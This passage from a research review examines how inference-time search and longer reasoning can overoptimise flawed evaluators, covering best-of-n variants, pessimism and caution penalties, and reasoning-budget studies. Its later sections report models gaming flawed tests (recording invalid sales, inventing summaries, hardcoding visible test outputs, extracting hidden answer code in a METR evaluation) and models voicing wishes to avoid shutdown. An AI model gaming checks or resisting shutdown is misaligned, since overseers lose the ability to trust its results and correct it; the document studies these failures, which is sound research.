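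Khalaf and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt and a reward model of the same size scored them. They set the true score equal to the reward model's score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made the true score fall as the reward model's score rose. With both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the true score rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. When the two scores disagreed only in the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. This confirms that the calculation works, but the researchers had put the errors at the top of the ranking themselves.

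A more realistic test used trained evaluators. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The evaluators were Pythia models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each evaluator scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where best-of-n overoptimised, its gold score peaked and then fell, while tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak without falling afterwards. If an evaluator disagrees with the gold model at every strength of selection, the best λ is 0, which means no search.

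These results are average gold scores, so they do not measure accuracy directly. They also show little advantage over stopping best-of-n at the right number of samples. The main benefit is that a developer who has already drawn too many samples can still use them safely.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to separate the number of samples from the strength of selection. A parameter β sets the strength, and a larger β means gentler selection. The algorithm has three steps:

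1. Draw n outputs and score them. Find the cut-off c for which the average of max(0, (score − c)/β) over all n outputs is exactly 1.
2. Give each output the weight w = max(0, (score − c)/β), so that anything scoring below the cut-off has no chance.
3. Go through a set of n outputs in order and accept each one with probability w/M, where M is the weight of an output with the highest possible score. Return the first one accepted.

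Suppose four samples score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The cut-off is then 0.5, because that gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. M is 5, so the algorithm accepts the third sample with probability 20% and the fourth with probability 60%. If it accepts nothing, it returns a fresh sample from the base policy. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues returned the best-of-n answer instead, because total rejection happens mostly when n is small and best-of-n is still fairly safe.

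With many samples, this procedure produces the distribution that maximises

average proxy score − β·(C − 1)/2,

where C measures how far the search's outputs have moved from the base policy, as in the regret bounds. The weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no output becomes more than 11 times as likely as under the base policy. With an exponential weight of the same β, the factor can reach about 22,000, and the rejection step would need tens of thousands of samples.

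The guarantee says that once n is at least a constant multiple of (R/β)·log(R/(β·ε)), then up to constant factors

regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

Here C describes the better policy used for comparison, ε is the evaluator's average error, and R is the top of the scale. The guarantee does not depend on n, the number of samples. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the guarantee then matches the lower bound for any method. With ε = 0.01 and C = 16, each term is 0.04. The corresponding error term for best-of-n reaches 1, the whole scale, at 10,000 samples.

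The guarantee sets a minimum, so performance can still decline as n grows if it starts above that minimum. The minimum depends on β, as the three-answer example shows. The table gives the results with unlimited samples.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.6% | 28.0% | 0.5% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0.78 |
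| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.00 |

A well-chosen β beats the best-of-n peak of 0.91, but a β a hundred times too small returns only flawed answers, even with more samples.

### Results against best-of-n

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They used four reward models and drew about 20,000 answers to each question. The table shows how much search changed Mistral-7B's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy with a single answer, so going from 40% to 44% correct is a change of +10%. Best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism both used 8,192 samples, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best-performing β.

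| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The clearest test of why search can reduce accuracy used OASST, the smallest of the four reward models. On GSM8K, best-of-n with OASST was 3% to 12% less accurate than a single answer for all four base policies in the comparison. InferenceTimePessimism, using the same evaluator, was 0.3% to 5.2% more accurate than a single answer. The lower accuracy therefore came from how strongly best-of-n selected for high OASST scores.

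Limiting the search added little with the better evaluators. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but with ArmoRM on GSM8K, Mistral-7B clearly did better under plain best-of-n. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K question and found that ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one. With enough samples, best-of-n gets such a question right, and limiting the search only hinders it.

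The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because β was the best of those tried while n stayed fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well. They expected this for answers that are simply right or wrong, for which best-of-n is nearly optimal in their theory. InferenceTimePessimism might have a larger advantage under finer measures of quality, such as whether every step of a proof is correct. A small test on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbot answers, was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

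### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Weaker selection reduces the damage from almost any kind of evaluator error, so these results do not show that the errors come from unfamiliar outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested that explanation more directly by penalising unfamiliar outputs. They consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it treats all departures from the base policy alike, whether or not the evaluator is likely to misjudge them.

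Their method, caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, taken from one of its intermediate layers. The training data are the base policy's own answers to practice questions, without any labels for correctness. The small network should predict well on typical answers and badly on unusual ones, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The search then returns the answer with the highest value of

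proxy score − λ · (prediction error).

Caution penalizes the same kind of prediction error that reinforcement learning researchers use as a curiosity reward to encourage an agent to explore.

Yu, Wu and Block used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy and OASST as the evaluator, with up to 512 samples per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical. The table shows the peak accuracy over all sample sizes, then the accuracy at 512 samples, both in percent.

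| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution nearly eliminated the decline in accuracy on GSM8K and raised its peak by 3.3 percentage points. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at 512 samples. At 512 samples for both, the relative improvement is 13.4%.

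On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer, worked better than the penalty combined with the reward model's scores. This fits the idea that OASST is unreliable on unusual answers, but it also means that the search that worked better used no judgement of quality.

A control experiment suggests that the reward model's own representations contribute to caution's benefit. Yu, Wu and Block repeated the GSM8K test with a predictor trained to match a randomly initialised network. Final accuracy was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution and 71.2% for the reward model alone in the same experiment. Larger predictors had about half the training error of simpler ones but gave slightly lower GSM8K accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well.

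Part of the improvement may come from filtering out badly formatted answers rather than from better judgement. The prompt required the final answer in a fixed format, and typical answers followed it. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the required final line first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first. Yu, Wu and Block acknowledge that the penalty helps in this way on easier problems. The reward model's 1.7% on BigBench-Hard also suggests that many of its chosen answers failed on format, because many of the questions have only a few options and guessing should score higher. Ranking overlong, badly formatted answers highly is still an evaluator error, but a simple format check could remove those answers with much less computation.

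They also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model, by a margin that grows with √(log n). In this model, the evaluator is exact on familiar features and wrong only about unfamiliar ones, which have no effect on true quality. Penalising unfamiliarity therefore doesn't reduce true quality in the model, but it could in practice, because real answers can be both unfamiliar and good.

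### Ensembles of evaluators

Another approach is to train several evaluators and use their average or lowest score. If one evaluator overrates an output, the others may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) reported that such ensembles reduce overoptimization, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that they do not eliminate it.

Errors that all the evaluators share put a limit on what an ensemble can do. If each of k evaluators has error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

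σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the correlation between evaluators' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five evaluators cuts the error variance by 40%, and no number of evaluators can cut it by more than half. Evaluators trained on the same human preferences can easily share errors, such as overrating long answers.

Shared errors matter even more at the top of the ranking. Suppose that, in the three-answer example, an ensemble detects nine out of ten flawed answers and ranks them last, but every member overrates the remaining tenth. The expected true score peaks at 0.99 with 59 samples, compared with 0.91 with 38 samples for a single evaluator. It falls to −0.26 at 10,000 samples, which a single evaluator reaches at 1,000. The ensemble allows about ten times as much search before the same loss, but it doesn't prevent the decline.

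Later work has found shared errors among other kinds of evaluator, including the language-model judges in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Another obstacle, which Yu, Wu and Block note, is that training a good reward model takes resources similar to those for training a base language model, so organisations typically train only one per domain. Caution needs just one reward model and a small predictor, but its penalty depends on that reward model's representations. If the reward model represents a flawed answer in the same way as a typical one, the prediction error will be small and the flawed answer will receive little penalty.

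### What limiting the search costs

HedgeTune needs true scores, which developers lack in most uses of a learned evaluator. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Errors in those scores then carry over to the tuned setting. The calibration set must also be large enough to include the rare outputs that cause the decline. In the three-answer example, one answer in 1,000 is flawed, so a set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no flawed answers. In that case, HedgeTune would find no turning point, and its result would wrongly imply that more search always helps.

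The other methods also need tuning. InferenceTimePessimism did best when β was chosen by accuracy on the test questions, and Huang and colleagues found that avoiding overoptimisation entirely usually required tuning β. For caution, any λ from 0.6 to 0.8 worked well on GSM8K, but Yu, Wu and Block expect the best value to vary with the task and the reward model.

Every method also loses some good outputs. Suppose the base policy writes a brilliant answer once in 10,000 attempts and the evaluator correctly gives it the highest score. Best-of-n with 30,000 samples returns such an answer 95% of the time, but a quantilizer with q = 10% returns one only 0.1% of the time. Neither score nor rarity distinguishes a brilliant answer from a bad one that wrongly gets a high score. Caution could distinguish them if brilliant answers are familiar to the reward model, but an original solution to a hard problem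 may not be.

A setting that is safe and useful for one task can be poor for another. Suppose the three-answer example used a harder question, where good answers make up 1% of the base policy's outputs instead of 10%. Picking from the top tenth then gives an ordinary answer 89% of the time, and the expected true score falls from 0.98 to 0.09. Picking from the top 1.1% raises it to 0.82. On the easier question, that stricter setting lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.82, because it returns flawed answers nine times as often. Caution showed a similar difference between tasks. The combination of reward model and penalty lost 1.5 percentage points from its peak on GSM8K, where its predictor was trained, but 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard.

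## Longer reasoning inside a single model

The methods in the previous section change how a search uses an evaluator's scores. Many language models now use extra compute differently, by writing a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Users can often control the amount of reasoning through a token budget or a setting such as low, medium or high. Like raising n in best-of-n, changing this setting doesn't change the weights. But the model never produces a list of scored candidates, so it is unclear how far the results on explicit search apply.

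### Likenesses and differences

A model working on a hard problem often proposes an approach, checks it, drops it and tries another. Its own judgement acts as an evaluator, and a longer chain of reasoning gives it more candidates to judge. If the model tends to approve some kind of wrong answer, it has more chances to reach one in a longer chain.

Even then, more reasoning need not do harm. If the model stops at the first answer that passes its own check, extra attempts on any one problem don't make the accepted answer less reliable, just as when writing programs until one passes a fixed test. If the model instead keeps every candidate and returns the one it rates highest, the process works like best-of-n, and a longer chain of reasoning can push it towards the answers it overrates most.

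Best-of-n always returns its top-scoring candidate, but a reasoning model doesn't have to. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that when a model called Inkling was raised from low to medium effort, it solved 21 new questions but failed all four attempts at five it had solved before, a net gain of 16. Chance could explain some of these losses, since a model that gets a question right a quarter of the time fails four times in a row 32% of the time. Still, a longer chain may never produce the correct answer, whereas adding samples to a best-of-n pool keeps every correct candidate already in it.

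Reasoning models also respond weakly to explicit scores. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions and stated how many points each question was worth. A system maximising its total score on a limited budget should usually work harder on questions worth more points. The correlation between points and effort was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths. In the longest exam, effort correlated far more strongly with a question's position (−0.48), as models worked harder on the early questions. This is evidence against treating reasoning as score maximisation, although a model could divide its time badly between questions and still choose carefully among possible answers to a single question.

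A chain of reasoning can also correct the judgement that guides it. For example, a model can check its solution to an equation by substituting it back in, much as a Go program can play out a line until the stones are captured. This helps only if the check adds information, since a model that rereads a flawed argument may approve it again.

Long reasoning is potentially riskier than best-of-n sampling because the number of samples limits how much more likely best-of-n can make any output, while text that a model reads before answering has no comparable limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that limiting a prompt's length gives no useful bound on KL divergence, because one line can change a model's behaviour substantially. The same should apply to a chain of reasoning, since the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. An answer that it would almost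 never give immediately can become nearly certain after a few paragraphs.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. With set budgets, they requested a specific amount of reasoning, using token limits for Claude and open-weight models and the built-in effort levels for OpenAI's models. With natural length, they left the reasoning length up to the model, drew five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

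The simplest task describes two items, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2, but the prompt also contains up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. Another task asks the model to estimate a student's grade from facts such as hours of study and sleep. The third gives a list of clues and asks which person has which property, as in a logic grid puzzle. The table gives the results for three of the nine models.

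| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable with set budgets, weak decline with natural length | Falls from 70% to 30% with natural length and five distractors |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Falls from nearly 100% to about 80% with set budgets | Improves with set budgets | No clear change |
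| Predicting grades without examples | Gets worse with set budgets | No clear trend | Gets worse with set budgets |
| Logic puzzles | Falls with natural length, goes up and down with set budgets | Falls with natural length | Falls sharply with natural length |

The set budgets are the better test of whether extra reasoning causes the decline, because a natural-length response may be long because the model is already confused. On logic puzzles, for instance, the longest natural-length responses often contained repeated second-guessing, and the decline was more consistent than with set budgets. But set budgets are an imperfect test, since the prompts also told the model to "think harder" or used similar phrases, and asking for more tokens only modestly increased the length.

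In the counting tasks, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. This looks like search with a poor evaluator, where the model finds the right candidate and then rejects it. Familiar wording can also distort the evaluation. When Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox, models tried to apply the complicated solutions to those puzzles. o3 did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

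The grade predictions show a similar change in judgement. Study time correlated with the true grades at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on features such as sleep and stress. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. The examples added information from real outcomes, which is also what lets deeper search improve play in board games.

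More reasoning can also improve the qualities that a model checks but not others. *BVB* (2026) asks models to reconstruct a video in the 3D program Blender. Across three groups of models from the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generations, more reasoning effort generally improved visual similarity, while accuracy on factual details stayed flat or fell. *BVB* suggests that the models used the extra reasoning to refine shapes and camera motion without checking details such as the number of objects. Overall scores still rose from the lowest to the highest effort setting in every group.

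Such declines are not typical. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to cause them, and found none on standard arithmetic benchmarks. On the broader set of tasks in *GIM* (2026), raising effort from low to high improved several newer models by about as much as the gap between two different frontier models. Gains shrank at the highest effort levels, and GPT 5.4 Pro's top setting added almost nothing.

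Gema and colleagues also ran 15 safety-related tasks, most of which showed flat or noisy trends. The clearest exception was a set of questions about being shut down or replaced. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed no wish to survive fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed near 71%. The researchers chose this task for closer study because its trends were clear, so it is not representative of the 15. It also measures stated preferences, which Claude Sonnet 4 often described as possibly simulated, and it has no flawed score for a model to exploit.

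### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A fall in accuracy could mean that a model is exploiting flaws in its own judgement or just that it is losing its way. Exploiting a fixed evaluator should produce similar errors each time, because the evaluator keeps the same preferences. A model that loses its way should make different errors on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

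error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

The example with three kinds of answer shows what exploitation predicts. Each kind counts as a single option, and the good answer is the correct one. Each response is represented as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The average squared distance from the correct list is then 2·(1 − p_good), and the variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the three options.

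| Samples (n) | Good | Flawed | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 38 | 94.5% | 3.7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1% |

Up to the turning point, errors become less consistent as the search improves, because the few remaining failures are exceptions to a mostly correct pattern. Beyond it, errors become more consistent, until the system returns a flawed answer nearly every time. This kind of overoptimisation should therefore lower both accuracy and incoherence. The prediction assumes that the flawed answers are alike. If the evaluator scored many different wrong answers equally highly, the errors would look like variance.

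Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software engineering tasks and safety questions. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared responses to the same question, splitting them at the median length. On both science questions and software tasks, the longer responses were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. Exploitation of a fixed evaluator does not predict this pattern. However, a model may reason longer on some attempts because it is already undecided.

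Larger set budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence (variance's share of the error) for every model except Sonnet 4. Lower incoherence doesn't necessarily indicate exploitation, because the consistent part of the error can shrink at the same time. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.30 while incoherence falls from 50% to 45%, the consistent part falls from 0.20 to 0.165.

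Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help models backtrack and correct mistakes. They compare this with averaging several answers from o4-mini, which reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. If longer reasoning works partly like averaging, it should remove occasional slips but not mistakes a model makes every time.

These experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the target itself is wrong. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted (reward misspecification). Where such a gap exists, they worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

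### Cheating at different reasoning budgets

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings with deliberately flawed tests, where a model can score well by doing something its users do not want. In one, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it has to summarise an article but the file is empty, and it can pass an automatic check by inventing a summary. A third includes a unit test that only a wrong answer can pass.

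Six models ran at low and high reasoning effort. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens and high effort meant 16,000. All six exploited the flaws more often at high effort, most clearly the OpenAI models, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation. In the sales task, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

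With reasoning turned off, the two Claude models exploited the flaws at least as often as at any other effort level. Some exploits may therefore be immediate responses that a little reasoning corrects, while others may result from deliberate reasoning. Greater ability could also explain part of the increase, because in the coding settings a model counts as exploiting the flaw only if it passes every test, which requires solving the rest of the problem too.

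In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a stricter design, in which the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. They kept reasoning effort fixed but varied the number of submissions. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on one set of software tasks from 33% to 38%, and the success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

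The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. On a set of programming problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and report contradictory tests reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the software tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and request human help reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. A process that mechanically maximised the number of passed tests would not respond to such instructions.

A system can also combine long reasoning with explicit search. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents build large programs over many steps, guided by visible tests. Hidden tests then check whether the same features work in combination. One of the outer search methods, AIDE, repeatedly picks the version with the best score on the visible tests and has the agent develop it further.

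On a task to build a C compiler, the language model first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE's explicit search selected this program over the genuine compiler.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the gap grew. A program can improve even when this happens. If the visible score rises from 50% to 90% and the hidden score from 45% to 60%, the program does better on both, but the gap grows from 5 to 30 points.

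Task difficulty complicates comparisons between short and long runs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models cheated more as tasks became harder, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Harder tasks tend to need longer reasoning, so a correlation between length and cheating could come from difficulty alone. The direction of that correlation may depend on the benchmark.

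Long runs also give a model more time to fail. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal activity associated with a task going badly. Reducing activity along this direction, without changing the weights, lowered the cheating rate from 97% to 39%. A comparison direction, associated with tasks that are hard but progressing, lowered it only to 77%. Cheating late in a run may therefore come from a state that builds up after repeated failures, rather than from a larger search finding a better-scoring option.

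### Separating reasoning from training

METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies.

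| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It detected cheating in this model more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The proxy score and the true score clearly diverge in this evaluation, because counting every pass as a success gives a time horizon more than 20 times as long as counting only legitimate passes.

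METR's figures do not isolate the effect of inference compute, because they do not compare the same model at different reasoning budgets. Training also rewarded passing graders, so the model may have learned to cheat before the evaluation began. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR from its own use of the model have the same limitation.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can have a large effect on cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after this training. In every pair, the later model exploited flawed tasks more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in coding settings, which resemble much of the training, and 43% in other settings. The researchers cannot tell how much of the increase comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it teaches.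 Some earlier models were also too weak to get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a conjecture about how training could have this effect. If training rewards only a correct final answer, guessing an answer and checking that it fits is always better than giving up, and the reward does not distinguish it from a proper derivation. Training can also reverse the effect of longer reasoning. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained audio model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, but after training that rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, accuracy climbed to a peak of 76.5%.

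Comparing several budgets with the weights fixed removes only part of the confound. In best-of-n, the value of n doesn't affect how the base policy generates each sample. But an effort setting can change the model's output from the first token, and training may have taught the model to work differently at each level. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that higher effort changed how agents approached tasks as well as how long they deliberated. Separating the effects of training from those of longer reasoning would require training copies of one model with different rewards, then running them on the same tasks at several reasoning budgets.

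## Whether more search changes what the system is aiming at

Best-of-n avoids the complications of effort settings because only the number of samples changes. In the example with three kinds of answer, going from 38 samples to 1,000 lowers the share of good answers from 94.5% to 36.8% and raises the share of flawed ones from 3.7% to 63.2%. One could say that the system always aimed at high proxy scores and has become better at getting them, or that it used to aim at good answers and now aims at something else.

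### The fixed-ranking view

An evaluator gives each output a score that doesn't depend on how many other outputs the search examines. If answer A scores higher than answer B in a search with two samples, it also does in a search with two million. A larger search can find an output with a higher score, which changes what the system selects but not what it is aiming at.

This view fits a definition that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues proposed for a related problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle. Best-of-n is an optimiser by this definition,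 and its objective is the proxy score at every budget.

The example supports this reading. The table shows each kind's share of the selected answers divided by its share of the base policy's answers, which measures how strongly selection favours that kind.

| Samples (n) | Ordinary | Good | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 38 | 0.02 | 9.5 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 3.7 | 632 |

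Selection favours flawed answers over all others as soon as there are two samples to choose from. They are still uncommon at 38 samples only because the base policy produces them so rarely.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar situation, which they call suboptimality alignment. A system has the wrong objective but behaves well because of some limitation in how it pursues that objective. In one of their examples, a simple strategy for reaching the objective happens to do what the designers want, but a complicated one does not. The system behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated strategy. They were writing about optimisers that training produces inside a model, but best-of-n with 38 samples is in much the same position. In the catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues, the objective also stays fixed and the outcome results from growing capability.

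### The behavioural view

Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from what an agent does.

To see how the behaviour of best-of-n depends on the budget, suppose that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the rank of y, meaning the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher. The winner's rank u has density n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw, so

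π_n(y) = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π₀(y),

where π₀ is the base policy and π_n is the distribution of selected outputs. Taking logarithms gives

log π_n(y) = log π₀(y) + (n−1)·log F(y) + log n.

The last term is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect which outputs the system favours. The first term reflects the base policy's tendencies. The middle term reflects the evaluator's ranking, and it is the only one that grows with the budget.

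Suppose the base policy writes answer A 100 times as often as answer B, but A outranks 95% of the policy's outputs while B outranks 99.9%. With 10 samples, the system still returns A 64 times as often as B. The two are about equally likely at 93 samples, and at 1,000 samples B is more than 10¹⁹ times as likely as A.

The system's intended behavior depends partly on the base policy's habits. A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote for a purpose, so it seldom writes solutions that keep repeating the same step. The process verifier that Snell and colleagues tested gave such solutions high scores. With little search, the base policy's habits make up for the verifier's mistake, but more search gives those habits less weight.

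The same formula describes a compromise between two goals. The best-of-n distribution is exactly the one that maximises

average of log F(y) − KL(π ‖ π₀)/(n−1),

because the solution to this problem is proportional to π₀(y)·F(y)^(n−1). The system therefore acts as if it wanted a high rank and also wanted to stay close to the base policy. The penalty for moving one nat away is 0.027 at n = 38 and 0.001 at n = 1,000. Someone who judges the system by what it does could reasonably say that its priorities have changed.

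In the three-answer example, this observer would say that the system pursues good answers at 38 samples and flawed ones at 1,000. But on the behavioural view, more search doesn't always change the aim. If the evaluator ranks outputs by their true scores, more search only makes the system better at what people wanted.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason to doubt that any amount of observation could decide between these views. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both their reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all their biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the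 planner from it.

Any reward function is provably compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't narrow down its reward function, since the result holds even for an observer who can predict every action.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't reliably identify what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both planner and reward, and find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. These include an agent that wants nothing and just acts this way, and a perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does. Reversing both the planner and the reward barely changes the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues happiness well from one who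 pursues misery and always chooses the worst way to get it. The results assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove that a realistic account of human biases would be longer.

They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply.

In the three-answer example, such assumptions can change which answers the system appears to value most. Suppose one observer assumes that the system picks each kind of answer with probability proportional to e^(value), a common model of noisy but sensible choice. From the outputs at 38 samples, this observer infers that the system values good answers most, 3.2 units above flawed ones. At 1,000 samples, the same observer infers that it values flawed answers 0.5 units above good ones. A second observer, who knows how often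 the base policy writes each kind of answer and corrects for it, infers that the system values flawed answers most at both budgets.

The best-of-n formula can also be split into a planner and an objective in more than one way. In one description, the planner draws n samples and returns the best, and the objective is the proxy score. In another, the planner optimally balances a high average objective against varied outputs, and the objective is log π₀(y) + (n−1)·log F(y). Both descriptions give the same outputs at every budget, but n is part of the planner in the first and part of the objective in the second, so outputs alone cannot show whether the objective changed.

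But we can read the best-of-n program directly instead of inferring how it works from its outputs. It contains a scoring function and a loop that repeats n times, and nothing in it computes log π₀(y) + (n−1)·log F(y). The fixed-ranking view is therefore the better account of the mechanism, and it explains the behaviour at every budget with one evaluator and one base policy. The behavioural view is still useful to users, because they may now get flawed answers most of the time even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

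### The model or the model with its search program

Part of the disagreement is about what "the system" refers to. If it means the base policy, more samples don't change its aims, because the thousandth sample comes from the same distribution as the first. Selection happens after sampling, so the selected outputs might make the policy seem to have changed when it hasn't.

If "the system" means everything between the user's question and the answer, it includes the evaluator and the sample count. People usually talk about game programs this way. When they call KataGo superhuman, they mean the network together with its tree search, and they can't say how strong it is without knowing how many positions it examines.

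The boundary is less clear in other cases. In machine translation, the same weights propose the words and score the result, so "the model" includes the evaluator but not the search. A language model that can run code could write its own best-of-n loop and call copies of itself. It would then choose how many samples to draw, so the developer would no longer control the search budget.

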